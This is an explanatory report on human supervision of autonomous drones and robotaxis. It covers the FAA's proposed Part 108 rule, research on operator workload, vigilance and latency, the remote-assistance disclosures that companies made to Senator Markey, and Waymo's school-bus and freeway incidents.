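Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare. It says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of parcels by drone in 2026. If that means 300,000 to 900,000 flights of ten minutes each, the drones have flown 50,000 to 150,000 hours, and the two reported crashes of 2026 amount to one to four per 100,000 hours. That rate is closer to those of the U-2 and the A-10 than to that of the early Predator. The estimate is very rough, and newspapers may have missed some crashes. A falling delivery drone does much less damage than a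 falling Predator, but delivery drones fly over back gardens throughout the day.

### Part 108

American companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight have needed individual exemptions or waivers. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to make such flights routine. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2025), flights would normally stay below 400 feet, in areas the FAA had approved beforehand. Companies with larger drones or more complex operations would need a certificate and a training programme.

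The proposal would eliminate the pilot who is legally in command of each flight. A company would instead appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety and security of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee particular flights and step in where the system allows it. Neither would need a pilot's licence. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the company would have to train its staff, keep records and make sure they are fit for duty. Some staff would also need a federal security check.

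There is a good case for making the company responsible. At Nogales the pilot made the last mistake, but CBP and General Atomics had kept flying with a console that they knew would freeze. In Tolleson, Amazon decided how often to look for cranes. A supervisor with ten drones can't inspect each route, so it would be unfair to hold that person responsible as if they were flying. But a licence also gives its holder some standing to refuse a flight, as airline captains and dispatchers can. A flight coordinator whose only qualification comes from the employer may find it harder to ground a fleet when it is busy, so making the company responsible will work well only if companies protect coordinators who do.

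Most of the opposition concerns a different part of the proposal. Drones must now give way to crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this and give the drone priority, with four exceptions, which Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) sets out. The drone would still have to give way:

1. to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
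2. in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C);
3. to aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
4. over the most densely populated areas.

More than half of the comments in the first round dealt with right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). Many commenters said that rules that vary by location would confuse pilots, and some questioned whether crewed aircraft could give way to drones in practice. AOPA cited the Tolleson crashes as a reason to slow down. The GAO, the government's auditor, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

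The practical objection is strong. A pilot can't give way to a drone they haven't seen, and a delivery drone is much smaller than the airliner that the helicopter crew failed to avoid over the Potomac. Drones also have the most trouble detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The drone would therefore get priority in the encounters where each aircraft is least likely to notice the other.

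Supporters reply that a pilot can regain priority by broadcasting. In January 2026, the FAA and manufacturers discussed portable transmitters as an option for aircraft without built-in equipment, and the FAA reopened comments for two weeks to ask about such devices. If they prove cheap and reliable, they would resolve most of the safety objection, though private pilots would have to pay to reduce a risk that delivery companies create.

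The drone industry has complained mainly about delay. Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, said investors need to know what the rules will be, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that routine approval would help emergency response and inspection as well as deliveries. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, responded to the complaint about delay by saying the department had taken its time to avoid tying the rule to technology that would soon be out of date.

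The government missed the president's deadline of 1 February 2026. The FAA sent a final version of the rule to the White House for review on 10 July. It was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The text was not yet public. Meachum had said in July that the final rule would be very close to the version the public had already seen, so the pilots may not get the change they want on right of way.

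## Experiments on people who supervise several machines

A flight coordinator with ten delivery drones has little to do until something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who run industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such a job is harder than it looks. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator gets the rare, difficult cases. But people learn to handle difficult cases by handling ordinary ones, which the machine now handles. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator, may require the greatest investment in training one.

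Her argument contained few numbers. Researchers have since tried to supply some, often starting with how many machines one person can look after.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the usual estimate. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked it out from neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can be left alone, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person must then spend on it:

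fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can deal with ten other drones before the first one needs help again, for a total of 11. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, mentions a version of this calculation based on activity time, the total time a machine is working. If the drone keeps working while the operator deals with it, its activity time is 11 minutes, and dividing that by the one minute of interaction also gives 11.

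Mary Cummings, an engineer and former navy pilot, and her colleagues added waiting time (WT). A machine may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs a moment to understand the problem, or hasn't noticed it:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the same operator can handle 10/(1 + 2) + 1 drones, or about four. Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported in 2008 that waiting times cut the predicted number of simulated aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Losing track alone cut the number by 36 per cent even when the aircraft were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions.

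Both formulas use averages, so they leave out the timing of requests. If eleven drones each need one minute of attention in every eleven, one operator can handle them all only by working without a break for the entire shift, and only if the drones need help one at a time. In a storm or a power cut, several will need help at once. The formulas also treat the machines as interchangeable and assume that the operator's hundredth answer is as good as the first.

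The formulas set no upper limit on the number of vehicles either. A car that needs one minute of help an hour gives a fan-out of 61, because the formulas don't account for how those quiet hours affect the operator's attention. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, reports that some commercial proposals have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. By the simple formula, one person can manage 31 vehicles if each drives for half an hour between one-minute requests. If each vehicle also waits two minutes for help, it has to drive for an hour and a half between requests. Good cars may well achieve that, but the reviewers doubt that people can supervise so many, because their attention is divided and they understand each situation less well than someone in the vehicle would.

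### Long watches with little to do

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

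Supervising drones can be dull. Cummings and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted for almost half the time, yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it. The second-best performer habitually looked away and checked back at intervals, which was enough to help the vehicles when they needed it. This suggests that checking at intervals may be enough to supervise delivery drones on a quiet day, but only for problems that can wait until the next check.

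People can also pay too little attention because they trust the machine. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simulated cockpit. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all.

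Their mistake was understandable, since it makes sense to concentrate on two jobs when a third seems to be taking care of itself. An operator supervising several cars is in much the same position. The more reliable the cars are, the less reason the operator has to look at any one of them.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis of what happens as designers automate more of a task. Routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Robotaxis use both kinds of automation. An operator who has to say which lane the cones close does more of the thinking than one who is given a finished plan to approve.

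### How many cars can one person watch?

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University attribute much of this disagreement to studies that didn't distinguish watching machines from helping them. Their own 24 participants only watched. Each monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated cars driving around Coventry, for 15 minutes at a time, and passed any car that seemed stuck to an imaginary colleague.

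Their situational awareness, or grasp of what the cars were doing and would do next, was highest with five cars. They monitored best with five to seven and could manage nine for a while without getting significantly worse. With only three cars they began to micromanage, and often handed over cars that were not stuck. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes a pattern that fits these results: people perform best at a moderate workload and make more mistakes when they have too much or too little to do.

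Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, looked at what prompted the unnecessary interventions. Each car's video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the car had been stopped, and a short message explaining why it had stopped. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds. Once in each trial, the researchers left the colour unchanged during a long stop. Participants then intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss cars that did. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border had reassured people that the car was aware of its situation.

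The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions involved cars picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see whether anyone was getting in. Some participants suggested a camera inside the car or a message about the passenger's progress, and either would probably prevent many of these mistakes. But Coventry University also reports that too many messages distracted people, so the information might work better as sound.

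Participants mostly did what the car's message implied. They sent help in 92 per cent of cases where the message requested it, and left the car alone in 94 per cent of cases where it did not. This agreement could reflect good judgement if the cars were usually right about whether they needed help. The overall rate doesn't show how well participants handled cases where the car was wrong, which is when a human monitor is most valuable.

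The experiment was also much busier than a real control room should be. About once every ten minutes, each car produced a situation meant to tempt the participant to intervene, so someone with seven cars faced one roughly every 86 seconds. This lasted only a quarter of an hour, so nobody had time to get as bored as Mackworth's volunteers. The result of five to seven cars is useful for planning a busy spell, but not for deciding how many cars to give someone for an eight-hour shift.

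Better cars would make this harder. With five cars, participants had about 30 of these situations an hour. If each car produced one only every ten hours, a person would need to watch 300 cars to stay as busy, and nobody can watch 300 videos. Someone watching five such cars would wait two hours on average for a situation to occur. Watching live video therefore seems better suited to trials, when the cars are still quite bad, than to a mature fleet.

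### Helping several cars through road works

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested the other part of the job, responding to cars that ask for help. Its 23 participants, who had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation, guided simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. One to four cars asked for help at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through.

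The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so the participants only had to supply a path. They did this in three ways, in separate trials:

| Method | What the operator does | Minimum inputs per car without zooming out | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Picks one of the paths the car suggests | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks a series of points, which the software joins up | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
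| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path with the mouse | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants clearly preferred path planning, which also left cars waiting for the shortest time and kept them closest to the middle of their lane. Drawing the path was the worst method, and its disadvantage grew as more cars needed help at once. This is probably partly because drawing takes so many inputs, and someone who has to draw ten pieces of path for each of four cars will run out of time.

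Average workload across the three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, and lean towards two because they say satisfaction was highest there. The claim about satisfaction looks mistaken, because lower scores on their scale are better and they report −0.86 for one car and 0.47 for two. The results show that novices can handle two or three requests at once for two minutes, with some loss of performance, but they give no good reason to prefer two to one.

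Path planning also had the advantage that at least one suggested path was always good, which might not be true with a real car. The experiment therefore did not test whether participants would notice if all the suggestions were bad. Onnasch's meta-analysis suggests that people would struggle with this, because the software has already chosen and the operator only has to agree. Colley and colleagues recommend path planning as the normal method, with waypoints in reserve for when the suggestions fail. This is sensible, but operators who hardly ever place waypoints will be out of practice when they need them. Companies could have staff practise with waypoints regularly in a simulator.

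Other researchers have tried to give the operator more information without adding to the screen. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University were given a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Each participant monitored one simulated car or drone while up to three others rushed towards it. The drone was harder to monitor because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight on the ground for the car.

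Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload no higher. Both results held even when the researchers switched the screens off and left only the vest. Participants probably did not understand the scene better without a picture, however. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which self-ratings of awareness were more closely associated with confidence than with knowledge. A vest in a real control centre would also depend on the car's sensors, so it would not vibrate for a cyclist the car had missed. It may still be a good way to make an operator look in the right direction.

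### Remote driving and the 300-millisecond figure

Latency is a much bigger problem for someone steering than for someone choosing a path. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office warned robotaxi companies that latency "as small as 300 milliseconds" can reduce driving performance. The figure comes from a simulator experiment with 28 people that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019.

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises that experiment, in which Neumeier's team compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds people drove about as well as with no delay. At 300 they drove clearly worse in difficult tasks, such as steering around traffic cones, but could often cope when the task was simple or slow.

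So remote driving does not suddenly become unsafe at a delay of 300 milliseconds. In his 2019 presentation *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier himself listed 300 milliseconds as tolerable, citing a user study, though he set the requirement at 250. The experiment also tested people who were steering, which most of the companies that received Markey's letter do not let their operators do. A delay of 300 milliseconds hardly matters when an operator tells a stationary car which lane is open. It matters more if the car is moving and the operator's answer depends on where other vehicles are at that moment.

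A delay of 300 milliseconds can also be misread, because the figure may leave out delay already present in the equipment. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that a turn of the steering wheel in their simulator took 413 milliseconds to show on the screen before they had added any delay. Adding 300 brought the total to about 700. At 23 km/h, roughly the average speed in one of their test conditions, a car travels more than four metres in that time. Anyone who quotes a latency figure should specify whether it covers the whole time between the operator's action and its appearance on the screen or only the network delay.

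Their 25 participants made five drives past obstacles such as a construction site, a faulty level crossing and pedestrians getting off a bus. They corrected their steering more often when the delay was longer. With 300 milliseconds of extra delay and a fairly good picture, they drove at about the same speed as in the best conditions, but the researchers could not show this when the picture was poor as well. A company whose connection is getting worse may therefore do better to preserve picture quality than to reduce the delay by a few milliseconds.

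The experiment produced much weaker evidence about crashes, which matter more than speed. Participants crashed 2.3 times as often with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.7 and 7.6. This is a common weakness of such experiments, because twenty-five people in an afternoon do not crash often enough to show which conditions are dangerous. Researchers therefore measure steering and workload instead and hope that these are related to safety.

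Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators' heart rates, so that the system can simplify the display before someone is overloaded. They report that heart rates rose with a longer delay or a worse picture. However, their table of results also shows the interval between heartbeats getting longer with delay, which would mean a slower heart, and a higher heart rate with the better picture. Until someone resolves these contradictions, their data are not a good basis for such a system.

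Camera position seems to matter less. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, a view from the roof that included part of the vehicle made remote driving less demanding and less frustrating than the driver's view, but by no more than half a point on a nine-point scale.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

A remote operator who has just received a request may take far longer to understand the scene than the signal takes to arrive. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured this in 2017 with 34 people who watched animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between one and 20 seconds. Afterwards they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and said how fast each had been going relative to their own.

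Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, but improved little beyond that. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 280 metres in that time.

The clips showed a simple road from the driver's seat, and the participants knew what they would have to report. An operator who suddenly sees an unfamiliar junction through several cameras may well need longer. In a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need, Mutzenich (2022) assumes that they will inevitably have less situational awareness than someone inside the vehicle.

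This is why Cummings and colleagues think it is unsafe to expect an operator to take over a fast-moving car within seconds. As Colley and colleagues summarise their view, a remote takeover is reasonable only if the car is moving at less than 10 mph or has already pulled over. Tesla sets the same speed limit for remote driving. If the car is parked at the roadside, an operator who spends 20 seconds looking around only delays the passengers and perhaps the traffic behind.

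Operators can also be unsure when their help is no longer needed. In a Swedish project called HAVOC, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help with five events, two of which required driving with a steering wheel and pedals. They wanted a view all the way round the truck and did not know when it could drive itself again. Colley and colleagues took both complaints into account when they designed their own interface, which tells the operator when the car has taken over.

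### Students and trained staff

Most of these participants were young people from universities. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that future remote operators will also be young and comfortable with technology. That may be true, but operators will also have had weeks of training and handled thousands of requests. After the road-works experiment, one participant asked for the option to drive backwards, which a trained operator would have known the system already offered.

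Training would probably make staff faster than these students, so the limits on simultaneous requests may be too low for them. In *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, a Chinese team recruited 41 licensed air traffic controllers because it thought earlier experiments had lost accuracy by relying on students. A German team tested a remote-assistance workstation with 34 people who had the professional background that German law requires of a remote supervisor. The participants understood the simulated situations well enough and resolved them quickly, even while doing a second task. This is a good sign for remote assistance, though the test was a simulation and used typical scenarios.

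The students probably make staying attentive look easier than it is in the real job. They were fresh, they knew that researchers were watching them, and something happened every minute or two. Colley and colleagues stress that their operators were alert and refreshed, and call their results a best case. Real staff have to stay alert at four in the morning, in the eleventh hour of a shift, after a week in which nothing has gone wrong. Experience doesn't reliably prevent lapses in attention, and Mackworth began studying them because trained radar operators had them.

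Using real vehicles does not solve this either. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) tested three displays for remote drivers with full-size vehicles on an obstacle course. Its 18 participants were mostly students, and 13 had little or no experience of remote operation. Each spent about 45 minutes on the experiment, in good light, with only parked vehicles nearby.

Comparisons between designs should carry over to real control centres better than the numerical limits do. The same people tried all three methods in the road-works experiment, and professionals are unlikely to find drawing a path easier than picking a good one. Limits such as five to seven cars, or two or three simultaneous requests, depend more on who the operators are and how often something happens. A company should treat these limits as a starting point and test its own staff, including at the end of the night shift.

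### Waiting for a request instead of watching

Most of this research would support a control centre in which people wait for requests for help. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, describe one in which each remote operator handles a single vehicle at a time and a fleet manager oversees the rest. They prefer operators to respond to requests rather than search for trouble. They also cite an argument that nobody can help one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because understanding the one vehicle takes too much attention.

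This avoids most of the vigilance problem. An operator waiting for a request may be bored, but the request comes with an alert, whereas Mackworth's pointer jumped without warning. However, the operator starts each case without knowing what led up to it.

That seems a good exchange, because designers can do more about missing context than about wandering attention. The car can show why it stopped and replay the last half-minute, and it can usually stay where it is while the operator works out what is happening. A subtler risk is that the car's question will steer the operator towards the wrong answer. If the question is which of two lanes is open, the operator may not consider that both are closed. Interfaces should always offer an answer such as "none of these", and companies should check how often operators use it.

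But the exchange does nothing about a car that misreads a situation with high confidence and never requests help. Wolf and colleagues give the job of watching the fleet to the fleet manager, but they are not sure that this person would know enough about any one car to decide when to stop it. With hundreds of cars, the fleet manager will in practice see only what the software flags, and the software may not flag its own mistakes. Companies may find more of these errors by having people review samples of recorded driving. Reviewers can take breaks without missing anything. They can't prevent the first mistake, but they may catch it before the rest of the fleet repeats it.

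## Driverless taxis and the people who answer their questions

Staff in Waymo's control centres already wait for the cars to send requests. The company was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, so these staff have dealt with far more real situations than the volunteers in any experiment. Some of what they do is public because Senator Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff that month and published the replies.

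### From request to answer

Waymo calls its remote operators agents. Waymo's letter to Markey explains how they handle a request:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on without help.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that kind of request. Easy requests include checking whether the car is empty or clean. Harder ones include suggesting a path round an obstacle.
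3. The agent looks at the car's pictures and answers, on average within seconds of the request, though the car has usually resolved the question by then.
4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool of free agents.

Waymo has published a video in which an agent suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. Waymo tests the car's ability to delay a suggested move in every new software release.

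A separate group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. Its members, who all work in the United States, also have a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, they can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Under the definition Shi and colleagues proposed, this would be driving if the prompt went straight to the steering and motor, which is unclear from Waymo's description.

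### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratio was confidential, but these figures give about 43 cars per agent. That ratio is only a rough guide to workload, since some cars are always parked or charging and no agent is responsible for particular cars. About half the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan.

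The same figures show that remote agents cannot be steering these cars for most of their journeys. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Over 400,000 rides, that is at most 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile.

However, an answer takes only seconds, so 106 seconds could cover several requests per ride. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, said in November 2023 that its cars in San Francisco received remote help every four to five miles. At that rate, Waymo's agents would have 40 to 50 seconds for each request, which is probably enough. Waymo's staffing is therefore consistent with its cars needing help as often as Cruise's did, though it doesn't show that they do. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen a great deal, but doesn't give the earlier or current rate.

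Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staffing figure, though its fleet has grown. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). An average also does not show the worst hours, such as during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

### How the other companies differ

The replies to Markey also allow a comparison with four of Waymo's competitors:

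| Company | Control centres | What remote staff may do | One-way latency | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Answer questions, suggest paths | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (Philippines) | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | Several in the US | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | Not stated |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | Not stated | 12 hours |
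| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7¾ hours |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not stated | 7½ hours at the desk |

Before Tesla's staff resort to driving a car remotely, it must be stationary, and the system checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla allows this so that a car stopped in a bad place can move at once instead of waiting for someone to collect it. That seems a reasonable use of remote driving at walking or cycling speed, with those checks. It would be worrying if it happened often, and Tesla hasn't said how often it does.

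May Mobility runs driverless shuttles and taxis. Its staff approve manoeuvres that take a vehicle outside its normal permitted behaviour, so they mostly see the riskier decisions. They get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, which fits research on vigilance much better than a twelve-hour shift does. Managers also search the records for badly handled requests and turn them into training simulations. Richard Koos did something similar with the Apollo alarms, but May Mobility's simulations use faults that have already happened on a road.

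### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey's office made this the first finding of its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo argued that the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and that the number of requests means little when the car resolves most of them itself. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Tesla cited trade secrets. Nuro, which supplies driving software for other companies' vehicles, added security and privacy as reasons. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Motional came closest to answering, saying that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 per cent by 2026. Those percentages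 don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

A raw count of questions is a poor measure, as the companies say, because a car that asks whenever it has a slight doubt may well be safer than one that hardly ever asks. That is a reason to publish better numbers, such as how many answers per thousand miles changed what a car did, and what share of those answers were wrong. Markey had asked for something like the first. The second matters more for safety and would tell a competitor very little about the software. Waymo grades its agents on correctness, so it presumably has an error rate.

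Markey's other criticisms are mostly about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote operators abroad. These agents need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, though Waymo trains them in local road rules. Markey's office also objects that their latency is two-thirds higher than the American agents', but this matters little when an answer takes several seconds. Waymo says distance matters less than the network, and there is some support for this, since its two American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

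The objection about the licence is more serious, because agents answer questions about what signs and signals require, and traffic rules differ between countries. But the best-documented mistake by a Waymo agent so far came from one in Michigan.

The report overstates one finding when it says that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter does not include that claim. It describes limits on speed and acceleration, which would make bad advice less harmful but would not make the car reject it.

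### The 2025 audit

In 2025 Waymo let the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, watching training and daily work, and considered whether the agents' work counted as assistance or driving. According to Waymo's letter, they confirmed that the company follows the industry's best practice for remote assistance. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

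That best practice comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which Aurora says it led the work on defining remote assistance. TÜV SÜD was independent of Waymo, but it applied a standard the industry had written. The audit also assessed procedures rather than the accuracy of answers, so Waymo could train, certify and supervise agents exactly as the document recommends and still receive wrong answers from them. Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rate. A more informative audit would have independent people answer a random sample of recorded requests again, with plenty of time, and count how often their answers differed from the agents'.

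### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop as well. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the other direction. The sequence comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account:

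1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed.

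Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt. Only the Waymo car had stopped and sent a question to a human before passing.

The car in Austin could have rejected the agent's answer, but it had little basis for doing so. In the cyclist case, the car's sensors had detected someone about to cross the suggested path, which contradicted the advice. The Austin car had presumably requested help because it could not confidently identify what its sensors were detecting, and the answer removed its reason for waiting. The lane ahead was clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stay put.

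A better design would treat the two possible mistakes differently, because a wrong "yes" makes the car wait perhaps a minute longer than it has to, while a wrong "no" may lead it to hit a child. The car could wait for a second agent to agree before it acts on a "no", or stay where it is while its cameras detect anything like an extended stop arm. The wording could also be better, because the question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "no" doesn't show which of the two the agent meant.

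The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. Traffic was steadily passing the bus, which may have made it look inactive, but that is a guess. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated pictures because of high latency. Neither seems likely, because an agent in Michigan presumably had an American licence, and the stop arms stayed out long enough that they should have appeared even in pictures a fraction of a second old.

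### Software errors and agents' errors

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses in the autumn of 2025, for a different reason. NHTSA (2025), the federal road safety regulator, described one car that stopped for a bus, then drove round the front of it and down its side, close to children getting off.

Waymo traced this behaviour to an August 2025 software release, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, so it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and it counted 12 traffic citations connected with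 the fault.

As Waymo describes that fault, remote staff played no part in it. By January the car on East Oltorf Street should have had the fix, and it did stop for the bus, but the remote agent's answer then had much the same effect as the old software.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. A software update can correct every car within days, but agents will still give some wrong answers however well Waymo trains them. When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certificate and requires retraining. That makes sense if the agent was careless. But if the question or the picture was confusing, the next agent is just as likely to get it wrong, and blaming the individual would be too harsh, as it was after the Nogales drone crash.

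The Austin school district reported another case on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes one on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

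Neither agency has disclosed how many of the later violations began with an agent's answer. If few did, the software fix was inadequate, but if most did, the fix may have worked and the remaining problem is in the control centre. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could work out the number quickly. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, and he had already concluded that the December recall did not fully solve the problem.

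Waymo maintains that its software remains in charge whatever an agent answers. The software does control the steering and the brakes, but on East Oltorf Street a single word from an agent in Michigan determined whether the car passed the bus. Koopman's description of the agents as drivers fits that incident better than Waymo's description of them as advisers. Mary Cummings argued in a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum that taking the driver out of the car replaces human errors at the wheel with human errors in coding. The Austin incident shows that human errors also occur in the control centre, and a company can easily overlook these if it regards its staff as merely giving advice.

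### The closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

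On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It had already paused them in May after similar incidents, and it recalled its cars in June. Freeway rides resumed in July (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*), so the earlier correction lasted about four months.

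*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns junctions where a person directs the traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

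The DMV's and Waymo's public statements don't mention remote staff, so it is unknown whether they played any part in the closed-lane incidents. The cars may have misread the closure without registering any uncertainty, and so never requested help. They may have requested help and received a wrong answer, as in Austin. Or they may have entered the lane before anyone could reply, since a car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. The first explanation seems the most likely, because three cars running the same software made the same mistake, though three remote agents looking at the same badly placed cones could have done so too.

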